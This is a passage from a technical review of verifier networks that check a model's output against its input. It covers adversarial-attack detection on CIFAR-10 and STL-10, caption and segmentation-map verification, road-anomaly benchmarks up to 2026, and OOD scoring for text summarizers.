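An AUROC near zero means that the detector scored almost every attacked image as more normal than an ordinary image. Reversing the rule would not fix these detectors, because an attacker who knew about the reversal would push the score the other way.

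The verifier is far better than any of them, but more than half of the successful attacks still pass. Since almost every attack fooled the base classifier, its robust accuracy is around 43% to 45%, not much above the 38% for ContraNet with a normal classifier. (The attacks and classifiers differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Checking with a second network gives no protection by itself. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, training the verifier without hard examples reduced its AUROC from 81.7% to 1.0%, and 99.8% of attacks passed. The signatures, which are the method's distinguishing feature, don't improve detection either. Leaving them out raised the average AUROC from 79.1% to 83.2% and reduced the share of attacks that passed from 57% to 51%. They do make the verifier more accurate on ordinary images.

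The other detectors in the table had no adversarial training, so the comparison mainly shows the value of that training. A more revealing comparison would use the verifier itself as the classifier, since if it can recover "horse" from an altered image of a horse, it could output that label directly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report how often the verifier's top label is correct under attack. They acknowledge that detecting attacks can be as hard as classifying attacked inputs correctly when the attacker knows the whole system.

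### Another type of perturbation

Three methods of searching for an attack gave nearly identical results, even though the verifier had trained on only one of them. All three obey the same limit on each colour value. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried an attack that instead limits the total size of the change, measured as a Euclidean distance, so that it can change a few pixels a lot:

| Dataset | AUROC, limit per value | Attacks that pass | AUROC, limit on total | Attacks that pass |
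|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 57% | 64.5% | 96% |
| House numbers | 80.8% | 57% | 71.5% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 79.9% | 51% | 87.9% | 38% |

On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the verifier offers almost no protection against the second type. At a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it rejects only 2.7% of the attacked ones, so an attacked image is more likely to pass than an ordinary one. The AUROC of 64.5% does not reflect this because it averages over all thresholds.

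STL-10, a set of larger photographs, shows the opposite pattern, possibly because of image size. The second attack limits the total change to 3.0 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total of only $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.7$, so the second attack can make a larger change than any the verifier was trained on. An STL-10 image at its usual size of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values, for which the same calculation gives 5.2, so the second limit is stricter there. The verifier may therefore handle an unfamiliar type of change as long as it is small enough.

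None of these tests included OOD inputs, and a verifier of this design could be poor at detecting them. It has a softmax over the known labels, started as a copy of the base classifier, and was trained only on images for which one of those labels was correct. If the base classifier labels an elephant "horse", the verifier may well give it the same label.

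## Checking captions and segmentation maps

Most of the verifiers described so far check a single class name. A caption is also a kind of label, as is a segmentation map, which assigns a class to every pixel, and both can carry far more information than a class name. Choosing one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits. A map of 1,024 × 512 pixels with 19 classes could take up to 2.2 million bits, though the actual number is much lower because neighbouring pixels usually share a class. A wrong map should therefore conflict with the image much more clearly than a wrong class name.

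A detailed label can also be partly right. A segmentation map of a street may show the road and cars correctly but label a wooden box as part of the road. Rejecting the whole map would discard the correct part, so a verifier usually scores each pixel separately and shows where the map is wrong.

### Captions for flowers and birds

Che and colleagues tested Deep Verifier Networks on a caption generator trained on photographs of either flowers (Oxford-102, with 8,189 images) or birds (CUB-200, with 11,788). The verifier is the same kind of conditional autoencoder as before, but a vector of 128 numbers representing the caption replaces the class label. The OOD images came from the other dataset, the LSUN scenes, or COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

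| In-distribution and OOD data | AUROC | OOD images accepted at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, birds | 72.3% | 44.4% |
| Flowers, LSUN | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Flowers, COCO | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Birds, flowers | 68.4% | 60.2% |
| Birds, LSUN | 65.4% | 63.7% |
| Birds, COCO | 60.7% | 64.6% |

In the classification tests, the verifier's AUROC ranged from 86% to nearly 100%. The drop from those scores is surprising because flowers and birds look so different. Che and colleagues call the result "a powerful baseline", but they ran no other detector on this task, so we can't tell how hard the task is.

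They don't explain the low scores, but one possible cause is the amount of data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each label, while the flower system had only about 6,600 training photographs in total. Because captions vary from image to image, the decoder had to learn what many different phrases look like from few examples of each.

The penalty on shared information may also work less well. For captions, it has to remove colours and shapes from the image code, and the small network that detects shared information has to compare two long vectors instead of a vector and a class. If the network fails to detect the shared information, the decoder can ignore the caption.

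A third possibility is that the captions partly fit. A caption generator trained on flowers might describe a yellow and black bird as a yellow flower with a black centre. The colours are right, so the decoder could produce a picture with fairly low pixel error. Mistakes in the captions of real flowers would lower the in-distribution scores.

Two simple experiments would help separate these causes. The first would replace the generated captions of in-distribution images with the human descriptions that come with both datasets, to show how much the caption generator's mistakes matter. The second would shuffle the descriptions among the flower photographs to show whether the verifier uses the caption at all.

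### Redrawing a street from its map

Segmentation maps suit verification better because they record where everything is. A generator can draw a whole street from the map alone, so it cannot copy an unknown object from the input photograph. This avoids the conflict between image and label that complicates generators such as MoodCat's.

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to find unexpected objects on roads. A segmentation network has no class for a lost crate, so it mislabels the crate's pixels, for example as "road". The generator then draws road in place of the crate.

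Lis and colleagues train a discrepancy network that takes the photograph, the predicted map and the picture redrawn from it, and gives every pixel an anomaly score. Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel would not work, because the map doesn't record colours and a red car may be redrawn as blue.

Mismatched pairs are made by choosing random objects in the true map of a training image and giving each a different random class, so training needs no unknown objects. If a person is relabeled "pole", for example, the generator draws a pole there, and the discrepancy network learns to mark the pixels where the person stood. The other objects keep their correct labels, so each image provides examples of both right and wrong labels.

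The generator and discrepancy network were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. Lis and colleagues tested the system on Lost and Found, which shows small items left on roads, and on 60 of their own images with animals, rocks and other unusual objects. It did better than two measures of the segmentation network's uncertainty and an autoencoder trained on road texture. Versions of the discrepancy network that lacked either the redrawn picture or the map were less accurate but still competitive, so the redrawn picture did not account for all of the improvement.

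The system missed some animals that the segmentation network had labelled "person" and hay that it had labelled "vegetation". An animal labelled "person" still appears in the map as an obstacle, so a car could avoid it. The system also raised false alarms about correctly labelled objects that looked unusual, such as an odd fence.

Lis and colleagues also used redrawing to detect adversarial attacks that replace most of the segmentation map. Its AUROC was 98% to 100% on Cityscapes and 90% to 100% on a second set of street photographs. The attacks targeted only the segmentation network and were not designed to evade the detector.

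### Learning from the segmentation network's own mistakes

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, apply redrawing to ordinary segmentation errors as well as unknown objects. For ordinary errors, they use the segmentation network's real mistakes as training examples instead of making mismatched pairs artificially. They divide the training set into four parts, train the segmentation network on three, and collect its mistakes on the fourth. They repeat this for each part, so the mistakes come from the whole training set. A comparison network then learns to predict which pixels are mislabeled.

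They test the same comparison network without the redrawn picture, an ablation that was missing for MoodCat. The figures below are average precision (the area under the precision–recall curve) on Cityscapes. This measure averages the share of flagged pixels that are truly wrong as the detector catches more of the errors.

| Detector | Errors of FCN-8 | Errors of DeepLab-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 50.3% | 48.5% |
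| Comparison network, no redrawn picture | 52.2% | 48.8% |
| Comparison network with redrawn picture | 55.5% | 50.0% |

The redrawn picture adds a modest 3.4 points for one segmentation network and 1.2 for the other. It therefore provides some information beyond what is in the photograph and the map.

On scans of pancreatic tumours, the task was to predict how closely the segmentation network's outline matched the true one. The correlation between the predicted and actual match was 0.61 for redrawing and 0.63 for an earlier method that checks whether the outline has a plausible shape. Averaging their predictions raised the correlation to 0.68, so the two methods seem to catch different errors.

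For unknown objects, Xia and colleagues don't train a comparison network. The score at pixel $i$ is the cosine distance between the segmentation network's features for the photograph $x$ and the redrawn picture $x'$:

$$c_i = 1 - \frac{h_i(x) \cdot h_i(x')}{\|h_i(x)\|\,\|h_i(x')\|}$$

Because the generator sometimes draws known objects badly, a filter replaces this score with one minus the softmax probability wherever that probability exceeds 0.999.

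They tested the method on StreetHazards, a dataset with 250 types of unknown object. It reached an average precision of 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for maximum softmax probability, and an AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 87.7%. Without the filter, AUROC fell to 81.9%, well below the softmax score. But the filter also treats the segmentation network's most confident mistakes as normal.

### Objects that disappear into the road

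Swapping labels imitates only one kind of failure. Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, describe three things that can happen to an unknown object:

- The segmentation network gives the whole object one wrong class, as when it labels a bird "person".
- It breaks the object into patches of several classes, so a dog becomes part person, part vegetation and part terrain.
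- It merges the object with the background, as when boxes become part of the road.

Label swapping covers the first case but not the other two. It also trains the discrepancy network on altered true maps, which are cleaner than the predicted maps the network receives in use.

SynBoost adds training examples from the "void" regions of Cityscapes, which contain objects outside the 19 classes. The discrepancy network receives the segmentation network's predicted map for the image and learns to mark the void regions as anomalies. Every known label is wrong in these regions, a case that label swapping never provides. However, SynBoost loses the advantage of training without OOD examples.

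SynBoost also measures how uncertain the segmentation network is at each pixel and how much the features of the photograph and redrawn picture differ. The discrepancy network uses these measurements as inputs, and the final score averages them with its output. An ablation on the Lost & Found part of the Fishyscapes benchmark shows how much each addition contributes. The false positive rate follows OpenOOD's convention, so it is the share of ordinary pixels flagged:

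| Version | Average precision | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis, rebuilt by Di Biase's team | 6% | 48% |
| SynBoost's network, label swaps only | 15% | 63% |
| With void regions in training | 39% | 64% |
| With uncertainty and feature maps as inputs | 58% | 66% |
| With those maps also averaged into the score | 55% | 40% |

Most of SynBoost's improvement came from void regions, which gave examples that no label fits (24 points of average precision), and from extra inputs that included the segmentation network's own uncertainty (19 points). Both gains are larger than the 5 to 9 points by which the SynBoost versions varied between training runs. On the benchmark's hidden test set, SynBoost reached an average precision of 43.2%, compared with 5.7% for the rebuilt resynthesis method and 2.9% for a softmax-based score.

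### Road benchmarks from 2021 to 2026

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on two new test sets with hidden labels. The anomaly track has 100 images with unknown objects anywhere in the scene, and the obstacle track has 327 images with objects on the road.

| Method | Average precision, anomalies | Average precision, obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0% | 15.7% |
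| ODIN | 33.1% | 21.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 37.2% |
| SynBoost | 56.4% | 70.3% |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5% | 85.1% |

Redrawing clearly beat the detectors adapted from image classification but lost to maximized entropy, which trains the segmentation network to be uncertain about objects from an outside dataset. Chan and colleagues attribute the weakness of the redrawing methods to the discrepancy network.

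Low false positive rates can be misleading on these tests. Image resynthesis had a false positive rate of only 4.7% on the obstacle track, but there are about 326 road pixels for every obstacle pixel, so only about 6% of the pixels it flags at that threshold belong to obstacles.

By 2026, the best methods performed much better. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, report 96.6% on the anomaly track for their own method and list 95.3% on the obstacle track for MultiShiftSeg. None of the ten earlier methods in their comparison redraws the image from its segmentation map, and they describe the field as moving away from reconstruction because it takes too much computation. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8% on the anomaly track without retraining.

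Segmentation networks have improved too, so these figures don't show that redrawing is obsolete. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists ODIN at 91.5% on the anomaly track, up from 33.1% in 2021. The difference presumably comes from a newer network and its training. SynBoost's score in the same comparison is still the 56.4% from 2021. A fair test would combine redrawing with a current segmentation network and a current image generator.

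Two recent methods include parts of a verifier. He and colleagues compare image features with the names of the known classes, but their score uses the best match among all classes. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, report the best results so far on the obstacle track with a model of $p(h \mid y)$, the density of local image features given the true class. At test time, however, they add up the densities for all classes:

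$$p(h) = \sum_y p(h \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The result measures how familiar the features are, whatever label the map gives them. Using only the density for the predicted class would turn it into a consistency check without changing the trained model. A crate labelled "road" would then pass only if its features resembled road, rather than any of the 19 classes.

High scores on these benchmarks may not carry over to all driving conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) argues that existing tests lack varied weather and complex scenes, and proposes a new benchmark that includes them.

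### Scoring a text's input and output separately

For systems that write text, one can also score the input and the output separately. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, do this for summaries and translations. They average the model's internal vectors over the words of the input to get one vector, and over the words of the output to get another. For each, they fit a normal distribution to the training data and a second, background distribution to a broad collection of texts. The score of a vector $v$ is the difference between two Mahalanobis distances:

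$$\text{RMD}(v) = \text{MD}_{\text{train}}(v) - \text{MD}_{\text{background}}(v)$$

A high value means that the text resembles general writing more than the training data.

They compared these scores with perplexity, which measures how improbable the model considers its own output, and with an agreement check. The agreement check uses a separate language model to judge whether the article supports the summary, so it is a verifier in the sense used here. The summarizer had trained on BBC news. The last two columns show how well each score's ranking of summaries matches people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

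| Score | AUROC, CNN and Daily Mail articles | AUROC, Reddit stories | Match with ratings, BBC only | Match with ratings, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 90.9% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Agreement check | 44.0% | 70.9% | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Input distance | 82.8% | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Output distance | 95.8% | 99.8% | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The distances are excellent at detecting unfamiliar texts but almost no help in identifying good BBC summaries. The agreement check is the best predictor of summary quality on BBC articles, but it detects OOD inputs poorly. Its poor detection is not necessarily a fault, because if the summarizer produces a faithful summary of a CNN article, the article and summary agree, and a verifier should accept them.

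Separate scores for the input and output can miss a mismatch between them that an agreement check can detect. Suppose a system swaps the summaries of two BBC articles, one about football and one about an election. Both summaries are now wrong, but the articles and summaries are still typical of BBC news, so scores that depend only on the input or only on the output don't change. The output vectors used by Ren and colleagues may partly reflect the mismatch, because the model also uses the article to compute them. But the method fits separate distributions to inputs and outputs, so it does not learn which outputs belong with which inputs.

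Adding the ranks of perplexity and output distance gave a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings across all sources, higher than any single score. When the system could decline to summarize some texts, the combined scores also gave the best average quality at almost every refusal rate. Replacing perplexity with an agreement check might improve the combination, since the agreement check correlated more strongly with the ratings than perplexity did, both on BBC articles and across all sources.
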